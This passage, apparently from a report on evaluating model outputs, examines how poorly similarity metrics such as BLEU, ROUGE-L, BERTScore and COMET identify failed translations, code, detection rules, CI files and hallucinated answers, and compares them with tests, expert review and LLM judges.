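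The two restricted comparisons leave out slightly different passages. For the expert scores, the researchers dropped passages 3, 8 and 10 from the drug book only. Their published BLEU scores for each translation give the 47.4% gap only if passages 3, 8 and 10 of *On Mixtures* are also dropped, although the models translated those passages well. Dropping only the three drug book passages gives a BLEU gap of 44.3%. The conclusion still holds, since the experts saw almost no difference between the remaining translations, while the BLEU scores were still far lower for one group than for the other.

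The references probably account for part of the gap. An output can match either of the two references for *On Mixtures*, but the drug book has only one. When the researchers scored the *On Mixtures* translations against one reference at a time, BLEU ranged from 0.13 to 0.36, compared with 0.24 to 0.46 with both references. The models may also have seen the published translations during training and reused some of their phrasing. Both effects raise the scores for *On Mixtures* without making the drug-book translations worse.

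### Pooling the books before binning

Suppose an evaluator puts all 60 translations into one list, sorts them by BLEU and divides them into five quantile bins of 12. The study's published scores give this result, with failures defined as expert scores below 87:

| Bin | BLEU | From *On Mixtures* | From the drug book | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.064–0.168 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.169–0.200 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
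| 3 | 0.214–0.285 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.290–0.332 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.336–0.457 | 12 | 0 | 1 |

BLEU separated the two books almost perfectly, but beyond that it gave very little information about which translations had failed. Nine of the 12 failures in the table are in the two lowest bins, but all 24 translations in those bins come from the drug book, which has 11 of the 12 failures. Picking 24 of the drug book's 30 translations at random would find 8.8 failures on average.

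The BLEU score also didn't track how bad a translation was. Claude's version of passage 8 had nine critical errors and the second-worst expert score, 21.8, with a BLEU score of 0.194. GPT-5's version of the drug book's first passage had a BLEU score of 0.193, but an expert score of 99.3. The worst translation had the lowest BLEU score, but the experts gave 95.7 to the translation with the third lowest.

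An evaluator who read a few failures in the lowest bin and labeled the whole bin as failed would mislabel seven acceptable outputs and miss seven real failures in the higher bins.

The lowest bins are even less useful when the hard text has no disastrous translations. Without passages 3, 8 and 10 of the drug book, 51 translations remain. The ten with the lowest BLEU scores all come from the drug book, and all ten pass, though four of them contain a critical error. The four translations that fail all have higher BLEU scores, so someone who read only the lowest ten might wrongly conclude that these were the worst translations and that even the worst were fairly good.

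Binning each book separately puts translations from both books in the lowest bins, but it can't make BLEU more informative. The drug book's five bins of six translations contain 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2 failures, from lowest to highest score. The only failure in *On Mixtures* is in the fourth bin. Someone who read the lowest bin of each book would find three failures in 12 translations, compared with five in the lowest pooled bin.

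Pooling did better on that count only because the drug book had more failures and its translations happened to score lower. If the harder text had been the one with two references, pooling could have directed readers away from the failures. It is safer to bin each text separately and read more outputs from whichever text has more failures. The same applies to a security team whose tasks differ in how freely answers can be worded.

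### Embedding and trained metrics

BERTScore and COMET were better than BLEU at identifying failures in the pooled Galen translations. For both metrics, the 12 lowest scores include eight of the 12 failures, while BLEU's 12 lowest include five. BERTScore's six lowest scores are for the six translations of passages 8 and 10.

Zainaldin and colleagues criticize COMET because its scores obscured how bad these six translations were. The experts gave them an average of 33.8, compared with 91.4 for the rest of the drug book, while COMET averaged 0.725 for the six and 0.773 for the rest. Such a narrow range makes it hard to choose a cutoff score, but it doesn't affect quantile bins.

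BERTScore may have been low for passages 8 and 10 because they list obscure ingredients, rather than because the translations were bad. All six translations of the two passages were bad, so the data can't distinguish these explanations. Among the translations of passage 10, the one that the experts scored lowest had the highest BERTScore. Counting rare words in the Greek would have identified the same two passages before any translation was done. About 40% of the words in passage 8 and 43% in passage 10 were rare in a large collection of Greek texts, compared with at most 23% in any other passage.

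The correlations with expert scores also differ sharply between the books. In the drug book they were 0.85 for BERTScore, 0.62 for COMET and 0.42 for BLEU. In *On Mixtures*, where almost every translation was good, they were −0.10, −0.07 and −0.08. A metric may identify very bad translations and still be useless for ranking acceptable ones, so its correlation on one set of outputs does not reliably predict its correlation on a set with a different spread of quality.

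Small data sets like this one can't cover every kind of error, so He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) created errors deliberately in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. For translation, they used one human translation as the output and another as the reference. They damaged the output in a known way and checked whether the average score fell.

Several metrics failed a test in which the researchers cut off the end of the text. On news summaries, BERTScore's precision rose as more text was cut, which offset the fall in recall and kept the combined score from dropping. The researchers suspect that different summaries of an article tend to agree more at the beginning than at the end. Every metric passed the test on WMT translations, which were mostly single sentences. A response plan is closer in form to a summary, so BERTScore might not penalize a plan that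 lacks its last few steps.

COMET-QE, a version of COMET that uses no reference, failed when the text was cut short and when the output just copied the source. BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, failed when the output repeated itself. He and colleagues do not list negation as a blind spot, which is mildly reassuring for cases like the reversed Exchange instruction. But a metric passed a test if its average score fell even slightly, and a slight fall may not move an output into a lower bin.

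BLEU passed all the translation tests. The researchers warn against giving this result too much weight, because metrics based on language models agreed better with human judgment in other studies. A metric that detects deliberate damage to a translation may still give a sound paraphrase a low score.

Newer metrics still have some of these weaknesses. Lavie and colleagues summarize tests from 2025 in which metrics scored fluent but irrelevant text too highly and scored very poor outputs erratically. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) built one of these test sets, which includes empty strings and text in the wrong language. Erratic scores on very poor outputs are a particular problem for score bins because an output that belongs in the lowest bin may end up in a higher one.

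Trained metrics also become less reliable when developers tune their translation systems to score well on them. When Lavie and colleagues left such systems out of the 2025 comparison, COMET-22's agreement with human judgments of whole systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at about 0.77. A metric is therefore a poor choice for finding failures in a system tuned to score well on it.

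In the 2026 results, the clear gains came from language models acting as judges, even without a reference. Moving from word matching to embeddings to trained metrics didn't bring steady improvement. On single outputs, the embedding-based BERTScore fell below spBLEU, and the trained metric COMET-22 was only slightly ahead of chrF. The Hunyuan team's judge, TransRubric, uses Gemini 3.6 Flash to list errors and their severity in the style of MQM. Its correlation with human score differences was 0.744, compared with 0.736 for the same model in WMT's official results. A correlation of 0.744 leaves about 45% of the variation in those differences unexplained, and some of that is probably disagreement among the raters.

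## Code, comments and configuration files: scores checked against tests and experts

Researchers who study generated code can run a program to see whether it works, then compare the result with its similarity score. This is a firmer standard than the human judgments translation researchers use to check their metrics, because those judgments vary between raters.

### Working and broken programs with similar scores

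Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, compared BLEU scores with unit test results for Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote Python. They prepared 164 small programming problems, each with a reference solution and unit tests, 7.7 on average. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. They counted a program as correct if it passed its tests, and computed its BLEU score against the reference solution. They plotted the scores of correct and incorrect programs for four randomly chosen problems. The scores of the two groups overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

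One reason is that many different programs can do the same job. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) also found little correlation between BLEU and success, and gives variable renaming as an example. A new name changes every n-gram that contains it but doesn't affect the program's results. Replacing "<" with "<=" changes only one token but can break the program. *VerilogEval* (2023) shows a similar overlap for code that describes computer chips, though its plots cover only two tasks.

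CodeBLEU is a variant of BLEU that also compares the code's structure and data flow, so it should be less sensitive to wording. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) tested it on Java programs that run several threads at once. Errors in these programs may appear only when the threads take their steps in a particular order, so ordinary unit tests can miss them. The researchers had 23 models solve 115 problems, compiled each program and ran a model checker, a tool that systematically tries the possible orders up to a set limit. They used only the parts of CodeBLEU that compare structure and data flow, but the scores of correct and incorrect programs still overlapped substantially.

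As in translation, the scores look more useful when averaged over whole systems. In the published figures for the 23 models, average CodeBLEU has a correlation of about 0.72 with the share of correct programs. Even so, Zephyr 7B had a higher average than WizardCoder 33B (0.531 against 0.458), although it produced only 4 correct programs out of 115 and WizardCoder produced 48.

The hard labels contain errors too. Huang and colleagues read 115 of the 829 programs that had passed every check and found that nine were wrong. In one, each thread made its own copy of an object that the threads were supposed to share, so there was no conflict for the checker to detect. They did not audit the failed programs in the same way, and they counted a crash of the checker as a failure. These errors make the comparison somewhat less reliable, but they probably don't explain such a large overlap.

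### What overlap does to inferred labels

In the threat-intelligence procedure, people read a few outputs, called anchors, in each bin and mark them as failed or passed. The other outputs in the bin get their labels from the anchors' score ranges. If an output's score falls where the failed and passed ranges overlap, it is a boundary case and someone has to read it.

Suppose the scores within a bin are unrelated to whether the programs work, and the anchors happen to be two failures and two passes. When the anchors are sorted by score, the six possible orders of failures and passes are equally likely. Both failures score below both passes in one order and above both in another. So a third of the time, a score cutoff seems to separate failures from passes, and the evaluator uses it to label other outputs even though it doesn't predict whether they work.

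More anchors make this mistake less likely. With five failures and five passes, only 2 of the 252 possible orders completely separate the two groups. But on average, the two ranges then overlap across about half of the bin. Someone has to read every output in the overlap, and any labels inferred outside it are still arbitrary.

Meng and colleagues report that people read less than 1.5% of the instances. If they read the same share of every bin, they read at most seven outputs in a bin of 500, including boundary cases. Such a low share could mean the scores separated failures from passes unusually well, or readers marked too few anchors to notice an overlap.

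### Malware-detection rules

One of the tasks that Meng and colleagues scored with BLEU was writing YARA rules, which security software uses to find malware in files. As Hadi, Yasmin and Shoker explain in *GenTI* (2026), a rule lists strings (text or byte sequences) and states a condition, such as which strings must be present and where. Meng and colleagues compared each generated rule with a canonical one, and the models' scores ranged from 0.089 to 0.482.

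These scores have the same weakness as BLEU scores for programs. A condition may end in "all of them", which requires a file to contain every listed string. If a model writes "any of them" instead, one string is enough, and the rule may flag many harmless files. In a rule of 60 tokens, the BLEU score would still be about 0.96 after this change. Another model might list different strings from the same malware and produce a rule that works just as well but scores close to zero.

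Security teams can test rules instead, and Meng and colleagues note in an appendix that analysts do this in practice. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) describes a test that runs existing rules on malware samples and on harmless files from fresh Windows installations and popular applications. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) evaluates model-written rules by their precision and the number of malicious packages each detects. Hadi and colleagues report a rule's similarity to its reference separately from its detection rate.

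*RulePilot* (2025) uses both similarity scores and tests to evaluate rules that search system logs, and warns that a wrong rule can get a misleadingly high similarity score. Expert reading can also miss errors. One rule, which the study presents as an improvement after expert review, keeps only log entries whose event name is both "CreateLoginProfile" and "ConsoleLogin". A log entry has only one event name, so the rule as printed would probably find nothing, and anyone who ran it would notice immediately.

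A test's reliability depends on the files it uses, and a team may have only one or two samples of a new threat. Still, testing YARA rules would replace labels inferred from BLEU with labels based on test results. People could then spend their reading time on playbooks and other outputs that can't be tested by running them.

### Comments that beat the reference

Code comments are written for other programmers, so they have no unit tests either. In *Using Large Language Models to Document Code*, Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write comments for 23,850 Java classes and methods that their developers had already commented. Two of the researchers compared a random sample of 709 generated comments with the originals. They rated equivalent comments 4 and those that also added useful information 4+. For methods, the individual operations in a Java program, the median BLEU scores were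 as follows.

| Rating | Meaning | Median BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not equivalent to the original | 18.11% |
| 2 | Needs major changes | 27.62% |
| 3 | Needs minor changes | 30.32% |
| 4 | Equivalent | 32.72% |
| 4+ | Equivalent, with useful additions | 20.17% |

BLEU scores generally rise with the raters' scores, but comments rated better than the reference score almost as low as the worst ones. Across classes and methods, 22.43% of the sample received this top rating, a 4+, and Guelman and colleagues conclude that BLEU penalized these comments unjustly. In one case, the developer's reference comment said only that the class was a simple property descriptor, while GPT-3.5 also described its parent class, properties and methods. The raters gave GPT-3.5's comment a 4+, but its BLEU score was 7.21% because few of its words occurred in the very short reference.

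The two raters chose the same category for 64.6% of the comments before discussing their differences, so the ratings are not exact. Some programmers may also prefer the shorter comment, but it would be hard to call the longer one a failure. An evaluator who extended a "failed" label to everything with a similar score would label it that way. For method comments, the correlation between BLEU and the ratings was 0.25 without the 4+ group and 0.08 with it.

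### Bins without information

Pordanesh and Tan (2024), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models (GPT-4) in Binary Reverse Engineering*, asked GPT-4 to explain 70 simple C programs from an online tutorial. They gave GPT-4 three versions of each program: the original, the original without comments, and decompiled code, which a tool reconstructs from the compiled program without most of the original names. For all three versions, most of GPT-4's explanations had BLEU scores below 0.2 against the tutorial's own.

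Pordanesh and Tan considered scores this low too unreliable for comparison, so they dropped BLEU and graded the model's answers to later tasks by hand. They did not report human grades for the 70 explanations, so the low scores could reflect bad explanations or good ones worded differently from the reference texts.

An evaluator could still sort such scores into quantile bins. If the scores carry no information and 20% of the outputs in every bin are failures, someone who reads five outputs from each of 20 bins will, on average, find no failures in six or seven bins and three or more in about one. This could easily look like a pattern. It is safer to read a random sample first and check whether the failures in it score lower than the passes.

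### Doc2CI: reading configuration files

In *Doc2CI*, Ghaleb (2026) examined why generated text differs from its reference, using configuration files for continuous integration (CI), in which a service automatically builds and tests software after each change. Developers write these files in YAML, a text format of named settings, or keys, and their values. Ghaleb collected 3,363 pairs of a task description and an example file from the documentation of GitHub Actions, CircleCI, GitLab CI and Travis CI. Sixteen models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, each wrote a file for every description, producing 53,808 files. These models were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their failure rates are dated.

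Nearly all the files (97.1%) were readable as YAML, but only 70.8% followed the service's schema, a formal description of the keys and structure it accepts. Similarity to the references predicted schema compliance poorly. On GitHub Actions, GPT-4o's files were more similar to the references than any other model's, but only 17.2% followed the schema. Documentation often illustrates a setting with a line or two, and GPT-4o tended to write similar fragments, which matched the references but were not complete files.

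Training on the references made this worse. After Ghaleb trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the pairs, its average similarity on held-out descriptions rose from 0.627 to 0.779. But the share of files that followed the schema fell from 81.0% to 56.7%, because the model had learned to write fragments.

Schema validation is also imperfect, since it can reject a fragment that answers the description well and accept a complete file that does the wrong thing. Someone had to read the files to check whether they did what the description asked.

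### How Ghaleb chose and judged the files

Ghaleb drew a stratified random sample of 385 files, using the service and the model as strata rather than the similarity score. The sample size comes from the usual formula for estimating a share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, assuming the least favorable case of a 50% share:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

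The number of files from each service was proportional to its share of the benchmark: 83 from GitHub Actions, 90 from CircleCI, 96 from GitLab CI and 116 from Travis CI. Within each service, roughly equal numbers of files came from each of the 16 models.

A researcher with CI expertise compared each file with its description and reference, then judged it usable, partial or unusable. A usable file does what the description asks, even if it differs from the reference or needs a trivial edit such as filling in a placeholder. A partial file uses the right mechanism but needs a real correction, and an unusable one does not do the task or breaks the service's rules. A second researcher independently judged 77 of the files and gave the same verdict on 66. On the other 11, the two researchers' verdicts were one step apart.

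Of the 385 files, 41.3% were usable, 31.7% partial and 27.0% unusable. The researchers also recorded 560 discrepancies between file, description and reference, and grouped them into six categories.

| Category | Discrepancies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 202 (36.1%) | The task asks for a database alongside the job, but the file runs the job inside the database's container |
| Omission | 135 (24.1%) | The file saves the test results but leaves out the requested coverage report |
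| Reference or data quality | 75 (13.4%) | The reference is not a CI workflow at all |
| Superfluous additions | 73 (13.0%) | The file includes a step that the description doesn't ask for |
| Invalidity | 72 (12.9%) | A CircleCI file uses GitHub Actions syntax |
| Surface variation | 3 (0.5%) | A job has a different name |

For the larger open models, only 7.7% of the discrepancies involved invalid YAML. More often, the YAML was valid but had the wrong meaning, which a schema check can't catch.

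### Tracing each discrepancy to its source

The main coder also recorded the cause of each discrepancy. In 432 cases (77.1%), the description was clear and the model got it wrong. Another 84 (15.0%) came from problems with the description or the reference, such as a vague description or a fragmentary reference that made a reasonable answer look wrong. In the remaining 44 (7.9%), the model had chosen a legitimate alternative.

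Documentation sometimes gives more than one correct answer to the same description, as on one GitHub page that follows a description with two example files. The first file passes all of a project's secrets, such as passwords, to another workflow, while the second passes only one secret. If a model's output matches one file, it will differ from the other.

Counting every departure from the reference as a model error would have misclassified 128 of Ghaleb's 560 discrepancies (23%). That percentage is a share of discrepancies rather than files, and a single file can have several. Meng and colleagues' list of failure types has no category for an acceptable alternative or a faulty reference, such as an outdated security advisory. Adding Ghaleb's three sources to the form that readers fill in would take little extra work, because readers already compare the output with the reference.

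### Range and frequency

Ghaleb cautions that the sample shows the range of failures but not how often they occur in practice, because every model has about the same weight. For example, 2.3% of the files were empty, repetitive or mostly prose, and nearly all of these came from the three CodeLlama models, which wrote about a fifth of the sample. Most developers would encounter such files less often, and a sample from actual projects might include no CodeLlama output and miss the problem entirely.

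The share of usable files varied even more by service, from 56.0% for Travis CI and 53.0% for GitHub Actions to 27.1% for GitLab CI and 26.7% for CircleCI. A team that uses only CircleCI should expect a much smaller share of usable files than the overall 41.3%.

The 41.3% figure is a reasonable estimate for all 53,808 files in the benchmark, because every model wrote the same number of files and the sample kept the services in proportion. To estimate the rate in practice, an evaluator would have to weight the models and services by how much people use them.

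### Large score gaps

Ghaleb also selected some cases by score. On 852 descriptions, at least one model scored 0.72 or higher and another scored 0.35 or lower. The researchers drew a random sample of 86 of these. For each one, they compared the highest-scoring file with the two lowest and agreed on the main reason for the gap.

The reason was a genuine failure, such as a placeholder or an essay instead of YAML, in only 18 cases (21%). In 51, the files differed mainly in completeness. Typically, the reference was a short fragment, which the best-scoring model reproduced while the others wrote a complete and often valid file around it. In another 15, the reference was not a CI workflow, and in the last two, the models chose different valid answers. Some CircleCI cases were hard to classify, but counting all of them as genuine failures would raise the share only to 37%.

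This result is partly due to the selection method. Requiring one very high score favors descriptions with short references, because a model can easily match a single line almost exactly. But an evaluator who starts with the lowest-scoring files will also encounter these short references. When the reference was the single line "permissions: {}", two CodeLlama models put the correct setting inside a complete, valid workflow and scored close to zero.

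## Question answering: turning a similarity score into a right-or-wrong label

Short references cause the same problem in question answering. The accepted answer to a trivia question is often a single name or date, while a model may reply in a full sentence. Still, researchers have often used similarity to such references to decide whether a model hallucinated, that is, stated something false as if it were true.

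Researchers need right-or-wrong labels to test hallucination detectors. A detector looks for signs that an answer is wrong without seeing the reference answer, for example by checking whether the model changes its answer when asked again. Testing one takes thousands of labeled answers. To avoid reading them all, many researchers compute each answer's ROUGE-L score against the reference, usually with the version that combines recall and precision, and label every answer below a fixed cutoff as wrong.

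### The 0.3 cutoff

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. The researchers also judged 200 answers from each of two datasets by hand. The automatic labels matched theirs for 96% of the answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 89% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. The TriviaQA prompt included ten questions with short answers, which probably kept the model's own answers short.

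The choice of cutoff still affected the model's measured accuracy, which on TriviaQA was 50.6% with a cutoff of 0.3, 45.6% with 0.5, and 39.4% when only exact matches counted as correct.

Later researchers adopted the rule, sometimes with other cutoffs. *Semantic Density* (2024) uses 0.3 but also tests values from 0.1 to 1. As the cutoff rises, the paper's new detector generally scores better and most of the other detectors score worse, so its lead depends partly on the cutoff. A 2024 paper in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applies a word-overlap cutoff only to answers of a few words. For full-sentence answers, the researchers found that the overlap with a short reference was always too small, so they had GPT-4 compare the answer with the reference.

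In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), Santilli, Goliński and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers. The ROUGE-L cutoff that agreed best with these ratings varied with the task and with how wordy the answers were.

Simple arithmetic explains the effect of wordiness. Suppose the reference has *r* words and the answer contains all of them, in order, among its *L* words. Recall is then 1 and precision is *r*/*L*, so

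$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2r}{L + r}$$

The score exceeds 0.3 only if the answer is less than about 5.7 times as long as the reference. With a one-word reference, a correct answer of six or more words always fails.

### Checking the labels

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested the 0.3 cutoff on answers from two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 3,610 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD (a reading test, used here without its passages). The prompt asked for the briefest possible answers, but the models often gave longer ones.

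Three of their examples show how the labels go wrong. The scores follow from the definition of ROUGE-L.

| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label from the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1813" | "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." | 0.15 | Wrong, though the answer is right |
| "Relief" (something a topographic map shows) | "Elevation" | 0 | Wrong, though the answer is acceptable |
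| "24 episodes" | "23 episodes." | 0.50 | Right, though the number is wrong |

Errors like the first, in which a correct answer is too long, were the most common.

For comparison, the researchers used GPT-4o mini as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Given each question, reference and answer, it labeled the answer correct, incorrect or a refusal. The researchers counted refusals as failures, although a refusal contains no false claim.

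On NQ-Open, 7.8% of Mistral's answers were correct according to the cutoff and 39.0% according to the judge. When the prompt included five example questions with short answers, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%. The examples brought the form of Mistral's answers closer to that of the references, so more of them passed the cutoff.

Three people then independently checked each of 200 Mistral answers from NQ-Open. The published rates correspond to the counts below, in which 70 of the 200 answers are wrong.

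| Method | Answers labeled wrong | Actually wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L cutoff | 167 | 67 | 40% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91 | 67 | 74% | 96% |

Both methods caught nearly all the wrong answers, but the cutoff also flagged 100 good ones, compared with 24 for the judge.

The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the 40% is not an estimate for ordinary answers. Over the complete datasets, if we treat the judge's labels as correct, the cutoff's precision averaged 63% for Mistral and 73% for Llama. This is better, but about a third of the flagged answers were still acceptable.

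Ranking answers by score was more useful than applying the cutoff. If we again trust the judge, a wrong answer had a lower ROUGE-L score than a right one about 83% of the time for Mistral and 88% for Llama. Quantile bins based on ROUGE-L would therefore have concentrated the failures in the low bins. BLEU, which Meng and colleagues used for playbooks, did much worse, at 68% and 62%, probably because many short answers tie at or near zero.

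### What a cutoff does to 1,000 answers

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a cutoff flags 80 of the wrong answers but also 180 correct ones.

| | Labeled wrong | Labeled right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Actually right | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Recall is 80%, but only 80 of the 260 flagged answers are wrong, so precision is 31%. Counting every flagged answer as wrong gives a failure rate of 26%, when the true rate is 10%.

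The cutoff flags only 20% of the good answers, but there are nine times as many good answers as bad ones. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same error rates would give 400 correct flags and 100 false alarms, a precision of 80%. If only 10 were wrong, the rates would give 8 correct flags and 198 false alarms, a precision of 4%. So the flags become less reliable as the model improves, even if the metric works as well as before.

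An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the overall failure rate. In the example, the cutoff flags 26% of all answers, including 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, so the true failure rate is (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 10%. But someone has to read a random sample to learn the error rates, and the correction doesn't identify which 180 flags are false.

The same cutoff is useful for deciding which answers to read. The 260 flagged answers contain 80 failures, whereas 260 random answers would contain 26 on average.

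### Detectors under better labels

Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right answer. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Janiak and colleagues computed the AUROC of six detectors with labels from the ROUGE-L cutoff and again with the judge's labels. The table gives the results for four of them on NQ-Open, without example answers in the prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found the words of its own answer. Semantic entropy samples ten answers and measures how widely their meanings vary. Eigenscore and eRank use the model's internal representations of its answers. The last row gives the results of treating longer answers as more suspicious.

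| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

The researchers report that perplexity's score for Mistral fell by 45.9%, but they divide the difference by the new score. Divided by the old score, the drop is 31%. Comparing perplexity with guessing, which scores 0.5, is more informative. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

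Some scores rose under the judge's labels. For example, semantic entropy's score for Llama on TriviaQA rose from 0.769 to 0.832. The larger problem is that the detectors' ranking changed. Janiak and colleagues had adapted eRank as a new way to detect hallucinations. On NQ-Open, it was the best of the six detectors for both models with ROUGE-L labels but well behind semantic entropy with the judge's labels, and they report it as a negative result.

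### How length creates apparent success

Label errors that have nothing to do with the detector can't produce such a reversal. Santilli and colleagues show that they pull every detector's AUROC toward 0.5. Let *A* be the true AUROC, *p* the share of answers labeled right that are right, and *q* the share labeled wrong that are wrong. Their result simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(p + q - 1)$$

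In the table of 1,000 answers, *p* is 720/740 and *q* is 80/260, so the last factor is 0.28. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.58, and a perfect detector would reach only 0.64. Every detector's margin above 0.5, the AUROC of guessing, shrinks by the same factor, so a large enough test would still rank the detectors correctly.

The ranking can change when the labels and the detector depend on the same thing, such as length. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 answers are long, and long answers are no more likely to be wrong than short ones. Then 20 of the 100 wrong answers and 180 of the 900 right ones are long. The cutoff flags every long answer and 60 of the 80 short wrong answers, so the confusion table is the same as before.

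Now consider a detector that checks only whether an answer is long. It carries no information about errors, so its true AUROC is 0.5. But 200 of the 260 flagged answers are long, and all 740 unflagged answers are short. If we count ties as half, its measured AUROC is

$$\frac{200}{260} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{60}{260} = 0.88$$

The useless detector beats the perfect one by 0.88 to 0.64.

Something similar seems to have happened with the real detectors. Under ROUGE-L labels, answer length alone beat all six detectors on NQ-Open for both models. Eigenscore, one of the more sophisticated detectors, correlated with length at 0.89 for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama. Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. On NQ-Open, four repetitions raised the measured AUROC (apparently for perplexity) from 0.852 to 0.964.

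Answers the judge labeled wrong did tend to be longer, and length alone still scored above 0.6 with the judge's labels. The judge could share some of the length bias, although Santilli and colleagues found that length affected LLM judges less than it affected the other methods they tested.

Flaws in how a benchmark is built can also make detectors look better than they are. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detectors on 12 models and, after controlling for such flaws, found that most of the established detectors performed near chance. Before those controls, a simple comparison of texts scored nearly perfectly.

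A security team could make the same mistake when it looks for causes of failure. BLEU gives lower scores to playbooks with extra steps. If complex attacks need longer playbooks, labels based on BLEU will make models appear to fail more often on complex attacks, even if they don't.

### One wrong name

The "23 episodes" answer was wrong but passed the cutoff because the rest of it matched the reference. In longer answers, a single wrong fact affects the score even less. Singh, Lodwal and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Model Insights*, found such errors when they asked language models to fill in model cards, documents that describe how a model was built and tested. They wrote 20 questions about each of 25 models, and annotators took the reference answers from the original research papers.

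In one answer, LLaMA 7B wrote that the translation model mBART had achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on the WMT-14 dataset. mBART's developers had tested it on WMT-16 to WMT-19, and their paper doesn't mention WMT-14. An expert marked the answer incorrect, but its BERTScore was 0.795, compared with an average of 0.509 for LLaMA's answers.

That pair shared a topic more than wording, so a ROUGE-L cutoff might have caught the error. It would not catch the same error in an answer that otherwise copies the reference. If the reference is "the model achieves state-of-the-art accuracy on the WMT-16 dataset" and the answer changes only WMT-16 to WMT-14, eight of nine words still match and ROUGE-L is 0.89, which is too high for any sensible cutoff to flag.

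Average scores also hid factual errors. ChatGPT-3.5 and LLaMA had nearly equal ROUGE-L averages, 0.205 and 0.196. An expert who read their answers about five of the models judged 25% of ChatGPT's completely correct and 32% incorrect. The expert judged none of LLaMA's completely correct and 83% incorrect.

### BERT-as-a-Judge

An LLM judge can recognize that "1813" and a full sentence give the same date, but running a large model on every answer takes a lot of compute. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model for the same job in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, with 210 million parameters. It takes a question, an answer and a reference, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

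The researchers collected answers for training and testing from 36 language models on 15 English benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, questions about a passage and mathematics. A larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference. The researchers used about a million labeled answers from seven of the benchmarks for training. Eleven people checked a random sample, and their 3,212 verdicts matched Nemotron's labels 97.5% of the time.

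The passage questions most resemble the tests above because the older method there was also ROUGE-L, applied to what the model wrote after "Final answer:". The table shows how often each method matched Nemotron's labels.

| Benchmark | ROUGE-L | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 14B | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 75.6% | 89.6% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 72.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
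| CoQA | 67.0% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 88.2% |
| DROP | 77.0% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.2% |

The small model was far more accurate than ROUGE-L on all four benchmarks. It also beat both larger judges on HotpotQA and SQuAD, which it was trained on. Gemma beat it on CoQA and DROP, which were not part of its training, and Qwen beat it on DROP. Because Nemotron supplied the labels for both training and testing, the small model may also have learned some of Nemotron's labeling tendencies, which would give it an advantage over judges that had not learned them.

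In the other two categories, the small model matched more of the labels than the older rule-based methods did, with 97.7% versus 88.8% for multiple-choice questions and 93.9% versus 87.3% for mathematics.

Training took about 20 GPU hours. A version trained on 100,000 answers took two GPU hours and did about as well on multiple choice and mathematics, but worse on questions about passages. Judging one answer takes about a fifth of a second on a laptop processor, so 10,000 answers would take a little over half an hour.

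Such a model could replace BLEU in a score-binned procedure for tasks with short factual answers, such as naming the vulnerable versions of a program. Correct answers that use different words or add explanation would then mostly stay out of the lowest bins. The model's probabilities are also fairly well calibrated, so roughly 70% of the answers it rates about 70% likely to be correct are correct. Each bin's scores would therefore indicate approximately what share of its answers are correct, which BLEU scores don't.

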